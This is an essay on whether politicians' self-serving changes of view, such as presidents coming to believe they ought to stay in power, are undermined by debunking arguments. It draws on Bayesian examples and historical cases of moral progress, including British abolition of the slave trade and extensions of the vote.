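Term-limit disputes concern one person's career, while *Institutional Flip-Flops* (2016), by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, looks at whole parties. It describes how American politicians, judges and commentators defend a view about an institution's proper powers with great conviction, then take the opposite view once it suits their side. Democrats and Republicans have repeatedly exchanged positions on executive power and on the filibuster, the Senate practice that lets a minority block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate.

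Posner and Sunstein's main explanation is a form of motivated reasoning they call merits bias. People who want a particular policy find it obvious that the president has the authority to carry it out. The constitutional question is usually difficult, with respectable arguments on both sides, so people who are thinking mainly about the policy can settle it without noticing. When the other party takes office, the opposite answer seems just as obvious. Posner and Sunstein also think that some politicians are being opportunistic, and that others have learned something, for example after seeing what a powerful president can do.

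People make these reversals when they lose power as well as when they gain it. A party that has just left the White House tends to start warning again about the dangers of a strong president. Holding power cannot explain why people change their minds on losing it, so self-interest must explain much of the change. The speed and regularity of the reversals also suggest that many of them are shallow. If politicians had come to value executive power for its own sake, they would keep defending it under a president they opposed.

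As a candidate in 2007, Barack Obama told the *Boston Globe* that the constitution did not let a president order an attack alone unless the country faced an actual or imminent threat. In 2011, as president, he ordered air strikes in Libya without asking Congress for approval. His lawyers argued that he didn't need it because the operation was limited and important national interests were at stake. Obama may have changed his mind about the constitution, or decided that preventing a massacre mattered more, or simply accepted a convenient legal opinion. Only the first two involve a change in what he thought was right, and the air strikes alone don't show which explanation is correct.

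Politicians do not always take the convenient side. In 2017 and 2018, President Donald Trump pressed the Republican-controlled Senate to abolish the filibuster for legislation, but Republicans kept it. They may have valued it, or they may have expected to need it when they were next in the minority. In January 2022, when Democrats had a narrow majority, all but two of their senators, including many who had signed a 2017 letter defending the filibuster, voted to set it aside for a voting rights bill. Their reversal might partly reflect learning, since they could point to new state voting laws as a reason, even though it looks like a clear example of merits bias.

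### Candidates who barely won or lost

Very close elections are the nearest thing to assigning office at random. A candidate who wins by a few votes is probably much like one who loses by a few votes, so later differences between them are likely to come from holding office. In *MPs for Sale?* (2009), Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller compared such candidates for the British parliament between 1950 and 1970. Conservatives who narrowly won died almost twice as rich as Conservatives who narrowly lost, while winning made no clear difference to the wealth of Labour candidates. Office can therefore serve a politician's interests very well, but we can't tell from the size of their estate whether their beliefs changed.

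Daniel Enemark and colleagues came closer to measuring values in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (2016). They recruited Zambian local politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election and had them play games for money that measured reciprocity, the readiness to repay a favour. Those who had held office reciprocated more. Reciprocity helps politicians keep their promises and work with opponents, but it also helps them exchange bribes for favours. Because the elections were close, selection cannot explain the difference, so the result suggests that holding office can change the norms people follow, but not that it makes them more selfish.

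In *Changing Minds? Not in Congress!* (2007), the political scientist Keith Poole used voting records to show that members of the United States Congress tend to take an ideological position when they arrive and keep it for the rest of their careers, however long they serve. One might expect more movement if power steadily pulled people's politics toward their own interests. But Poole's method places members on a scale from left to right, and a legislator could come to think of themselves as indispensable without moving along it. Each member also shares power with hundreds of colleagues. Presidents have far more power, but there is no comparable record of their votes from before and after they took office.

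## Does a self-serving origin discredit a moral view?

Even if holding office changes what some politicians think is right, their new views may be correct. Suppose a president comes to believe that she ought to stay in power, and her critics prove that she believes it because it suits her. She can reply that people sometimes reach the truth for bad reasons. Her critics then need a debunking argument, which tries to show that the cause of a belief undermines its support, without showing that the belief is false.

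### The argument step by step

The case against the president has four steps:

1. Her interests explain why she came to believe that she ought to stay.
2. They would have led her to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. If so, the fact that she believes it is no evidence that it is true.
4. Anyone who relied on her judgment, including the president herself, should therefore become less confident that she ought to stay.

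Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, holds that debunking arguments generally have a simple and valid form, and that whether one succeeds depends on its particular account of what caused the belief. For the president, steps 1 and 2 give that account.

In step 1, her critics must show that her view rests mainly on her interests, not just that her interests influenced it. Kumar and May (2019) argue in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that a bad influence leaves a belief unjustified only if the belief rests mainly on that influence. They discuss experiments in which researchers changed the wording or order of moral dilemmas. Wording and order have no bearing on right and wrong, but in most of the experiments the average answer stayed the same or shifted slightly without changing sides. People's answers must therefore have rested mostly on something else. If the president's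 interests only made her a little surer of a view she already held for other reasons, her critics have a weak argument.

Step 2 needs a moral judgment as well as psychology. Kumar and May give the example of racial bias in judgments about blame. Evidence of the bias undermines those judgments only because a person's race is no reason to blame them. Similarly, the president's critics have to assume that her wish to keep her office is no reason she ought to keep it.

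That assumption is easy to accept for a president, but it does not hold for the enslaved woman discussed earlier. Her interest in freedom is part of what makes slavery wrong, so a debunking argument against her view fails at step 2.

Step 3 is easiest to see in an extreme case. The philosopher Richard Joyce, whose work Kumar and May discuss, thinks evolution gave people moral beliefs because those beliefs were useful. He compares this to getting a belief about history by swallowing a pill. The belief might happen to be true, but someone who learns about the pill can no longer treat their conviction as a reason to think it is true.

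### How much her conviction is worth

Interests rarely work as reliably as a pill, so it helps to put numbers on the argument. Suppose 80 percent of presidents who ought to stay in power believe that they ought to, and so do 70 percent of presidents who ought to leave. These figures are invented. An observer who starts out thinking it equally likely that this president ought to stay or leave, and then learns what she believes, should calculate

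P(she ought to stay, given that she believes it) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.53

Her belief has raised the observer's confidence only from 50 to 53 percent. It is almost no evidence, because she would probably have believed it whether or not it was true.

Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* (2022) compares moral intuitions to medical tests. A good test is usually positive when the patient has the disease and seldom positive otherwise. Debunking an intuition is like discovering that the test gives far more false positives than the doctor thought. The table compares the president with a sound judge, whose probability of believing that she ought to stay would be 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false.

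| Observer's confidence from other evidence | After a sound judge agrees | After the president agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 22% |
| 50% | 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% |

An observer who had considered the president a sound judge, and had no other evidence, should lower their confidence from 90 to 53 percent on learning how her interests affect her judgment. If the observer had strong evidence from elsewhere, their confidence should hardly change. This illustrates one of Yeo's main conclusions, that a debunking argument should lower confidence by some amount rather than push it below a fixed level such as 50 percent. Yeo also points out that the argument affects only people who had given the intuition too much weight, so a voter who never relied on the president's word has no reason to adjust their confidence.

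The observer would learn more if the president instead concluded that she ought to leave. On the same figures, 20 percent of presidents who ought to stay don't believe they ought to stay, compared with 30 percent of those who ought to leave. Learning that she doesn't believe it should lower the observer's confidence that she ought to stay from 50 to 40 percent, three times the shift that her self-serving belief produced.

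Critics often make a different complaint, that she would think the opposite if she had lost her first election. Yeo argues that this should usually lower confidence in her view less than the charge that she would believe she ought to stay even if that were false. Many sound beliefs depend on accidents, like the injured minister's view that public buildings should be accessible.

### Good reasons that do no work

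A common objection to all such arguments is that they commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The president's critics would commit it if they concluded that she ought to leave. They can avoid it by concluding only that her belief doesn't support her claim. Kumar and May say that a person whose belief has been debunked should withhold judgment rather than deny what they used to believe.

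The same claim can also have a bad origin in one person and a good one in another. In Aytac and Rossi's *Ideology Critique without Morality* (2023), one person supports absolute monarchy because of childhood indoctrination, while another has read Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* and found its arguments convincing. Uncovering the indoctrination undermines the first person's belief but doesn't weaken Hobbes's arguments.

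The president may have good arguments too. Perhaps her likely successor really would start a war, and she has a reliable intelligence report predicting it. Philosophers distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and basing the belief on them. If she would want to stay regardless of what was in the report, she has a good reason but does not base her belief on it. Her conviction then adds no evidence beyond the report, so an observer should read the report and ignore how strongly she feels.

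Rebecca Clark, a critic of Aytac and Rossi's approach, worries that debunkers will reject true beliefs because one of their many supports is bad. Rossi (2025), in *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?*, concedes that one can imagine a person with ninety-nine good grounds for a belief and one bad one. He doubts that the beliefs that sustain real political orders are like that. In the cases he has in mind, better arguments exist but do little to explain why most people accept the belief.

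Rossi's reply is about whole societies, so it settles little about a single president, who may be unusually thoughtful. The president's critics have to find out which of her reasons matter to her, for instance by checking whether she still wants to stay if the intelligence report turns out to be wrong.

### Acceptance that power has produced

A president can usually support her own conviction by pointing out that her ministers agree with her and that most citizens accept her rule. Bernard Williams's test for such acceptance, discussed earlier as a way to find the cause of a belief, is part of a wider account of when a state may claim authority. Williams starts from the principle that might does not make right (*In the Beginning Was the Deed*, 2005). A state's ability to coerce people does not by itself justify coercing them.

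Some rulers do not try to justify themselves. The Spartans openly treated the Helots, whom they had enslaved, as enemies, and in at least one period Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the Helots when they took office. Williams regards this as a kind of internal warfare. But if a state tells the people it coerces that they would be wrong to fight back, it claims authority over them and owes them a justification. Williams says their acceptance of that justification "does not count" if they accept it only because the state has drilled them into it.

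Williams admits that it is hard to decide when coercive power has produced acceptance in the relevant sense. Almost every state runs schools, and these shape most people's political opinions to some degree. Prinz and Rossi (2017), in *Political realism as ideology critique*, explain how Williams tried to deal with this. He would imagine people thinking critically about how they came to hold their current beliefs. If they would give up a belief once they understood its history, their present acceptance of it does not help justify the state.

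One can similarly ask the president herself whether she would still hold her view of term limits if she saw that it had changed each time her term was about to end. If she says no, she has lost her reason for relying on that view. Answering yes is less informative, because she may just find new arguments for the view.

### Groups A and B

Aytac and Rossi develop the fullest political version of the debunking argument. They start with a patriarchal society in which people accept fathers' authority because they believe that "father has everyone's best interests at heart". If people keep believing this mainly because fathers teach it to them, fathers are in effect judging their own case. Similarly, a journal editor would be reckless to rely on an author's review of her own paper, even though the author might be its best critic.

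In Aytac and Rossi's general scenario, group A stands above group B in a hierarchy and has power over it. Group A comes to hold a belief, L, that makes the hierarchy seem legitimate. Because people tend to reason in favour of their own group, A's wish to keep its position has probably shaped L. A's power then leads B to accept L as well, whether or not anyone in A intends this. B's acceptance helps keep A on top, where it can go on spreading L. Aytac and Rossi call this self-justifying power.

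In this account, the original mistake comes from A's biased reasoning, not from A's power. Members of B reason in their own favour too, but they can't spread their conclusions as widely. A can also protect L from challenge, for example by controlling who teaches and who publishes, which keeps in place errors that open argument might have exposed. Members of B who have accepted L may then teach it to their children.

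Some circular reasoning is harmless. People have to use their eyes to check whether they see well, and this matters little unless they have reason to distrust their eyes. Circular reasoning becomes harmful when its source is untrustworthy, and A is untrustworthy about its own right to rule because it has an interest in the answer.

The harm is largest when people count the same opinion many times. Suppose a minister with no stake in the matter has a 60% chance of thinking the president should stay in office if she should, and a 30% chance if she should not. One such minister's agreement doubles the odds that she should stay, and agreement from ten who decided independently multiplies the odds by 1,024. But if the president promotes only ministers who agree with her, all ten will agree whether or not she should stay, so their agreement does not change the odds. She may still sincerely feel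 that ten people have confirmed her view.

Aytac and Rossi say that one should debunk a belief as the product of self-justifying power if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Hierarchical power explains why the belief is widespread.
- The belief's persistence helps preserve the social order that depends on that power.

Aytac and Rossi apply these conditions to neopatriarchy, a form of rule found in the Middle East and North Africa that combines a modern state with the traditional authority of men and elders. One of their examples is Turkey, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has often described his relationship with his voters as a family tie and portrayed protesters as unruly women and youngsters. Such language works because many people respect paternal authority. But people learned that respect partly from their fathers, and in neopatriarchal orders the state helps preserve fathers'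 authority through conservative family law. The government therefore appeals to a norm that its power helps maintain. Aytac and Rossi acknowledge that they do not know how much of the norm's survival is due to the state.

The two conditions apply to many beliefs. State schools in democracies teach children that whoever wins an election has the right to govern, and this belief helps elected governments stay in control. If schooling explains why most people hold the belief, it seems to meet both conditions. Aytac and Rossi accept that their test may discredit beliefs that support many states, companies and families. They add that any society needs some hierarchy to pass on its norms and that they are concerned with hierarchy beyond this minimum, though they do not claim to know what the minimum is.

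The argument works better if it treats exposure to criticism as a matter of degree. A belief that people can attack in newspapers and courts has had some chance to fail, so its survival is some evidence for it. A president's belief that she must stay in office for life has had much less chance to fail if she jails people who question it, so its survival is weaker evidence.

### Teachers and doctors

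Teachers also have power over what other people believe, and pupils mostly believe what teachers say. If that were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit most of what pupils learn at school. Aytac and Rossi reply that a mathematics teacher may be biased about whether pupils should obey her, but this gives her no motive to be biased about Pythagoras's theorem. She can also show pupils the proof, so that they no longer have to rely on her authority. In the political cases, by contrast, people in power teach that they themselves should have power.

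Patients cannot check most of what a doctor knows, but they can compare the results of medicine with those of faith healing, so their trust has some support that does not come from doctors. When an association of doctors says that only doctors should prescribe drugs, its word is weaker evidence because the claim protects its members' status. The claim might still be right, and one could test it by comparing places with different prescribing rules.

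A president's claims differ in the same way. Her long experience may make her an expert on the army or the budget, and her wish to stay in office need not distort everything she says about them. It is more likely to distort her claims about whether anyone could replace her. Those claims are hard to check against results, unlike the association's. Ugandans can compare Museveni's rule with what came before 1986, but not with what a successor would have done in 2006, because there was no successor.

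### Whether suspicion is enough

In *Against Realist Ideology Critique* (2025), the political theorist Matt Sleat says he thinks Aytac and Rossi draw too strong a conclusion. He points out that having an interest in a belief does not always lead to biased reasoning. In his view, a ruling group's interest in a belief gives others grounds for suspicion, but does not prove that nobody is justified in holding it. He argues that if suspicion were enough to discredit a belief, no hierarchy could pass the test, because every ruling group has an interest in the beliefs that support its position.

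Rossi answers with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to the truth. If we have good evidence that a process is unreliable, we should stop treating the beliefs it produces as justified, even though some of them will be true. He also accepts that his approach gives an argument against most hierarchies, other things being equal, and sees Sleat's discomfort with this as a political disagreement.

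Both are partly right about suspicion, which matters in proportion to how likely it is to be correct. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the president's interests have taken over her judgment and a 50 percent chance that she is still a sound judge. Averaging the earlier figures for these two cases gives a probability of 0.85 that she would believe she ought to stay if that were true, and 0.40 if it were false. With no other evidence, her belief should make the observer 68 percent confident that she ought to stay, compared with 90 percent if her judgment were certainly sound and 53 percent if it had certainly been taken over.

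Rossi's answer on hierarchies is less convincing. A test that every government fails can't help anyone, whatever their politics, tell a president who leaves office after losing an election from one who closes newspapers and stays in power.

Sleat also argues that it makes sense to accuse someone of motivated reasoning only if their belief is false. When parents refuse to believe that their child takes drugs, despite overwhelming evidence, we explain their mistake by their love for the child. On this view, critics of a ruling group must show that its beliefs are wrong, which requires moral claims of their own.

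This goes too far. If a blood test later proved that the child had never taken drugs, the parents would have been right by luck, and nobody should have relied on their word. An author who reviews her own paper favourably may also be right, but the editor should still find another reviewer.

Sleat's point that critics need an account of moral error is harder to answer. One can check how often a way of thinking leads to false factual beliefs. In the lawsuit experiments described earlier, for example, researchers could compare each side's predictions with what the judge awarded. But nobody has a list of correct moral answers to compare with a president's opinions. Williams also thought there was no agreement about what an account of moral error would look like.

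Critics can make part of their case without such a list. In the same experiments, plaintiffs and defendants came to incompatible views of what settlement would be fair. The difference came from the side they were on, and if the question had one right answer, at least one side was wrong. An outsider can therefore know that having a stake distorts judgments of fairness without knowing what the fair settlement was. The argument assumes that what is fair does not depend on which side one is on, which is a moral assumption, though few people would reject it.

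More broadly, Sleat objects that Aytac and Rossi cannot keep morality out of their theory. They try to because they think ordinary moral beliefs may themselves be products of past power. Sleat replies that this would justify examining moral values carefully, not abandoning them, and that refusing to use them is itself an ethical stance. Rossi says his side only wants to check whether power has distorted moral values before relying on them, not to abandon them. The case against the president holds whoever is right, because it already includes the moral premise that her wish for office is no reason for her to have it. That premise is much less controversial than her claim that she ought to stay.

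### What is wrong with a belief that serves power

Clark also questions whether biased reasoning is essential to the problem. In one of her examples, changes to land law lead the public to see private ownership as natural, without anyone reasoning toward a conclusion they want. In another, a ruling group lies to the people below it, who believe the lie because the group has authority. In both cases power spreads a belief that supports it without anyone deceiving themselves.

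Kreutz (2024), in *Radical Realism and the Motivated Reasoning Connection*, rejects both examples. He thinks the people who change land law are usually those who stand to gain, so motivated reasoning probably enters earlier. Open deception, he thinks, is so blatant that nobody needs a theory to expose it. But he agrees with Clark that the psychology matters less than Aytac and Rossi suggest. For Kreutz, the basic fault of motivated reasoning is that it produces circular arguments, and a critic who has found the circularity does not need to add a theory about anyone's motives. Rossi says that he and Aytac never meant motivated reasoning to be the only cause, and lists others, including control of information and pressure to conform.

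Kreutz's order of explanation does not fit every case. The parents who refuse to believe that their child takes drugs interpret the evidence according to what they wish were true, but they are not arguing in a circle. Their belief shares a more basic fault with the ministers' circular agreement, because both would probably have appeared whether or not they were true. Wishful thinking can cause this, and so can a circle that power maintains.

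Circularity can explain why citizens' approval is poor evidence, but anyone judging the president's own change of mind still needs psychology to tell whether she has deceived herself or is lying to the citizens.

### The critic's own interests

The president can also turn the argument on her opponents. The opposition leader who calls her corrupt wants her job, and would probably call her corrupt whether or not she was. A journalist may win prizes for exposing her. If a self-serving origin discredits a belief, she can say, then it discredits everyone's beliefs, including those of the philosophers who make debunking arguments. Buchanan and Levinson describe a similar worry about theories of ideology, that if ideology is everywhere, any attempt to evaluate it will also be shaped by ideology.

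She is right about the opposition leader, whose opinion deserves little weight for the same reason hers does. But discounting both opinions does not make her claim more likely to be true. An observer then has to rely on whatever other evidence there is.

Her claim about everyone is much weaker. *The Insidious Ambiguity of Ideology* rejects the popular idea that all thinking is ideological, and treats ideology as a bad way of thinking that anyone may sometimes fall into. Most people gain nothing from believing that torture is wrong or that parents should feed their children. Kumar and May argue that attempts to debunk morality as a whole fail because influences broad enough to be the main basis of most moral beliefs, such as emotion or evolution, are not clearly bad, while clearly bad influences, such as the order in which questions are asked, explain only a small part of what people believe.

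Some think debunking works better on narrow groups of beliefs, where one can show that a person treats like cases differently. A president who condemns a neighbouring ruler for staying in power for thirty years, but praises her own thirty years as experience, gives her critics that kind of evidence. They can ask what distinguishes the two cases without doubting all of morality or all of her moral views.

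Kreutz asks whether the standards of evidence that critics use might also be products of power, and leaves the question open. Aytac and Rossi reply that rules about evidence are less distorted than moral rules, because rulers depend more directly on people's ideas about duty and obedience. Sleat doubts that the gap is so large, since facts and expertise have become political too, as in the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. But that example also counts against giving up on evidence, because people could show that the claim was false by checking records, whoever found the result convenient.

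### Withdrawing trust without taking the other side

Someone who accepts the debunking argument should stop counting the president's conviction, and any agreement her power has produced, as reasons for her to stay. Aytac and Rossi similarly say that debunking a belief gives people some reason to withdraw support from the institutions that rely on it, at least until someone offers a better justification. It does not show that those institutions are illegitimate, since independent reasons may support them.

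To conclude that she ought to leave, an observer would need evidence that presidents in her position are more likely to believe they ought to stay when they ought to leave than when they ought to stay. This could happen if, say, bad rulers drove away everyone who might have told them the truth. Suppose 80 percent of presidents who ought to leave believed they ought to stay, compared with 60 percent of those who ought to stay. Her belief would then lower an observer's confidence that she ought to stay from 50 to 43 percent. But critics would have to support this claim about rulers separately, because evidence that her interests shaped her view does not establish it.

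An observer has to look for support that the president's interests could not have produced. An argument that others can check counts, even if she made it first. So does agreement from people who would lose if she stayed in office, or from officials whose careers she cannot affect. If a retired judge from a rival party examines the intelligence report and concludes that an election this year would start a war, the president's case is stronger, although her own belief is no better evidence than before.

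## How often moral progress also served those who changed

A president accused of self-serving change can also point out that many changes of values that almost everyone now approves of suited the people who made them. A self-serving direction would be a poor reason for suspicion if nearly all moral progress served those whose values changed, and a stronger one if most of it went against their interests. How often it served them depends a great deal on who changed.

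### People at the bottom

In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts known as Bett heard a public reading of the state's new constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom, won, and became known as Elizabeth Freeman. Cofnas (2019) uses her case in *A debunking explanation for moral progress* to illustrate how one group's claim to equality can inspire another to make the same claim.

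Freeman's belief that the constitution covered her served her interests about as directly as a moral belief can. The same is broadly true of women who demanded the vote and colonised people who demanded independence. But the leaders of such movements often suffered for gains that went to others. In 1791 Olympe de Gouges answered the French Revolution's declaration of the rights of man with a declaration of the rights of woman. The revolutionaries executed her two years later, and French women could not vote until the 1940s.

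It is also unclear how many people at the bottom changed their values at all. Freeman may always have thought her enslavement was wrong, and the constitution gave her a way to end it. Cofnas believes that most people in oppressive societies have always disliked their treatment and resisted when they could. If so, their opportunities to resist changed more than their values did.

### Powerful people who gained

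In 1980 the legal scholar Derrick Bell argued that Black Americans make progress toward racial equality only when it also suits white people, a pattern he called interest convergence. His main example was *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools. Lawyers had been attacking segregation for decades, and Bell wanted to know why they won when they did. He thought white policymakers had come to see segregation as a liability because it embarrassed the United States in its competition with the Soviet Union for influence in poorer countries, risked unrest among Black veterans of the Second World War, and held back industry in the South.

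The Cold War explanation has the best support. In 1952 the federal government told the Court in a brief that racial discrimination was supplying material for communist propaganda. Commercial interests played a part later. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, the philosopher describes how northern businesses pressed southern branches of department stores to desegregate because televised violence against protesters was making them look bad.

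Bell's critics, including the legal scholar Justin Driver, reply that "white interests" is too broad a category. White Americans disagreed about their interests, and many southerners expected to lose from desegregation. In a group that large, a reform will nearly always benefit someone. Bell was also explaining what courts and officials did, and a judge may rule against segregation because he worries about propaganda, without changing his idea of fairness.

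Elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites did this to prevent revolution. They think a smaller concession would have failed, because the poor had no reason to trust elites to keep a promise of help once the danger had passed.

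An example with invented numbers shows why the rich might grant the vote instead of promising redistribution. Suppose a revolution would be worth 50 to the poor over the next ten years, and redistribution would be worth 10 in each year it happens. The rich will pay only when the poor can threaten revolt, which is possible this year and in about one in five later years. A promise of redistribution is worth 10 now and an average of 2 in each of the next nine years, or 28 in total, so the poor would do better by revolting. The vote lets them redistribute every year, which is worth 100. The rich lose money by granting it, but less than they would lose in a revolution.

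Earl Grey, the prime minister who extended the British franchise in 1832, told Parliament that he wanted reform in order to make revolution unnecessary. This fits the theory well, but it suggests that values may have had little to do with the reform, because someone who gives people the vote out of fear may still think they have no right to it.

In *Women's Liberation* (2009), the economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt tried to explain why men gave up power over their wives. English husbands owned their wives' earnings until 1870 and most of their other property until 1882. Parliament changed both rules long before women could vote in parliamentary elections. In Doepke and Tertilt's model, a man would like his own wife to have no rights, but he wants other men's wives to have them, both because those wives include his daughters and because mothers with more say at home spend more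 on educating their children, whom his own children will marry. As education became more important for earning a living, the benefit to a man of other wives having rights grew until it outweighed his loss of control over his own wife.

Doepke and Tertilt support their model with historical evidence from England and the United States. The model plausibly explains why men's interests shifted, but nobody can measure how much a Victorian legislator's vote depended on concern for his daughters, or whether that concern changed his view of what wives deserve.

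### What Britain paid to end the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best-known case of a powerful country acting on a moral cause at its own expense. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted to free the slaves in British colonies in 1833, and Britain spent decades pressing other countries to stop trading slaves.

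The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly of disease. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

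Britain spent little of this on the campaign itself. Naval, diplomatic and legal costs came to 0.05 percent of national income, and compensation to slaveholders to 0.09 percent. Most of the estimate is business that Britons gave up, including 0.55 percent from the slave trade and its supplies and 0.54 percent from lower exports to the West Indies. Such losses are hard to measure because merchants could have moved some of their ships and money into other trades. The items also add up to 1.95 percent, although the printed total is 1.78. The difference equals the figure for lost exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out of the total to avoid counting some goods twice. The cost is therefore uncertain, but the estimate would have to be very wrong for Britain to have made money.

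The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition served British capitalism. He thought the sugar colonies were already declining and the new industrial economy needed them less. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher replied that the slave colonies were thriving when Parliament acted, so abolition was closer to economic suicide.

The trade figures support Drescher. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07. In the 35 years after the ban, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's thesis discredited. In *Slave Trade on Trial*, Martinez also rejects the idea that the slave trade died naturally as industrial capitalism grew. According to a review quoted on The Victorian Web, the historian David Brion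 Davis thought Britain would have done best by expanding the trade. Some historians still defend part of Williams's case. David Beck Ryden, for example, argues that a glut of sugar was cutting planters' profits in the years before 1807. That could help explain why the ban passed when it did, but not why Britain kept paying for decades afterwards.

Many Britons knew that abolition would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833, Parliament gave slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about five percent of GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The same post describes research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that ideology was the main factor in how members of Parliament voted on attempts to end the navy's anti-slavery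 patrols.

However, the politicians who made these decisions could gain office or standing from policies that others paid for. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the governing elite of 1807 hoped abolition would restore some of its lost legitimacy. In 1832 Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and formed the core of the abolitionist movement, helped the Whig party win and could then demand emancipation. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, adds that Parliament expected the United States to end slave imports in 1808 and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit.

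The Dissenters gained political influence, but they paid higher taxes and sugar prices like everyone else. Many also thought God would punish England for tolerating slavery, so they may have feared for their own safety. That fear could have helped change their values, but it does not make the change self-serving as defined here, because an informed observer would not have expected abolition to make them safer.

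### People with little at stake

Most people who came to oppose slavery were neither slaves nor slaveholders. Abolitionism usually succeeded first where few people depended on slavery. In the 1790 census, enslaved people made up about 6 percent of the population of New York, which passed a gradual abolition law in 1799. In South Carolina, where slavery lasted until the Civil War, the figure was 43 percent.

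One explanation is that people with nothing to lose could see more clearly that slavery was wrong. Another is that condemning it required little sacrifice, so they never had to choose between their values and their interests. Their opinions also often had little effect. Kaufmann and Pape say that most Britons had long considered slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, yet no significant group campaigned against it until the 1780s. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes the timing of the British campaign largely to the American Revolution and its aftermath.

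Economic dependence did not always decide people's views. In 1806, voters in Liverpool, the centre of the British slave trade, replaced their pro-slavery member of Parliament with an abolitionist. But he lost the seat the following year, after voting to ban the trade.

### Why the cases give no frequency

| Who changed | What they gained or lost | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people who claimed freedom | Gained freedom if they succeeded, risked death if they failed | Direction firm for the group, varies for individuals |
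| Women who demanded the vote | Gained political power, though some campaigners lost their liberty or lives | Direction firm for the group, varies for individuals |
| White officials who turned against segregation | Gained standing abroad and calm at home | Weak, because Bell inferred much of it from timing |
| Elites who extended the vote | Lost money and control, avoided revolution | Moderate for the threat, weak for any change of values |
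| Men who gave wives property rights | Lost control at home, gained security for daughters and better-educated families | Weak, because it relies mainly on a model |
| Britons who turned against the slave trade | Lost perhaps 1.8 percent of national income a year, though some politicians gained | Direction fairly firm for the country, size rough |
| People far from slavery who condemned it | Gained or lost little | Plausible, but without a good estimate |

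In five of the seven rows, the people who changed gained something important. That proportion depends on how the cases are divided, so it doesn't measure how much moral progress was self-serving. Splitting the British row into politicians, Dissenters and other taxpayers would change it, as would treating the ban of 1807 and the emancipation of 1833 as separate cases.

The researchers also chose these cases for reasons related to whether the change benefited those who made it. Kaufmann and Pape picked Britain because it was the most expensive international moral effort they could find. Bell, Acemoglu and Robinson, and Doepke and Tertilt looked for ways reform had benefited people who seemed to be giving something up.

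Even a complete list of successful reforms would be misleading, because powerful people can block reforms that would hurt them too much. Suppose a society considers 100 equally good reforms, half of which would benefit its rulers and half of which would hurt them. If 40 of the first group pass but only 10 of the second, then 80 percent of the society's moral progress will have served its rulers, even though only 50 percent of the proposed reforms would have.

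Cases that look separate may also have a common source. The 80,000 Hours podcast reports Brown's view that no lasting and successful moral campaign against slavery existed anywhere before the British movement of the eighteenth century, which then influenced the rest of the world. If he is right, counting each country's abolition separately would largely count the same event many times.

The cases therefore show that moral progress sometimes served the interests of the people who changed and sometimes greatly harmed their interests, but not how often each happened.

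### Whether self-interest can explain liberal progress

Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from this history. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses it to defend moral realism, which he defines as the view that people can know some objective moral truths. He argues that societies have been moving toward liberalism, meaning that they recognise people as moral equals, respect their dignity and oppose needless violence. Slavery is now illegal everywhere, about half of all countries are democracies, up from none in 1800, and Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about three.

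Huemer thinks that if each change had a separate cause, it would be a huge coincidence that they all fit the same liberal ideal. Abraham Lincoln freed most American slaves partly to win a war, but that does not explain why slavery also ended in countries with no such war, or why women gained the vote and governments gave up torture. He thinks the best explanation is that the ideal is correct and people gradually recognised it. He compares this to astronomy, where societies that once believed very different things have come to agree. He also argues that liberal beliefs do not look like the product of bias, because they oppose people's tendency to favour their own group.

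Cofnas replies that two ordinary causes, self-interest and empathy, can explain the whole trend. Most people do not want to be bullied or killed, which he thinks explains both why hunter-gatherer bands kept any one man from dominating them and why people pushed back when farming societies restored hierarchy. Empathy grows as societies become safer. *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, a novel written to awaken sympathy for enslaved people, turned many readers against slavery.

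Some of Cofnas's best evidence comes from revolutions. American colonists declared all men equal but left slavery in place, and French revolutionaries proclaimed equality but denied it to women. Cofnas asks why they applied equality only to themselves if they were discovering a moral truth. He argues that the spread of liberalism does not support moral realism, because it could have happened without any objective moral truths, but he does not claim to have refuted realism. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, similarly explains moral progress by cultural evolution and denies that realism can account for it.

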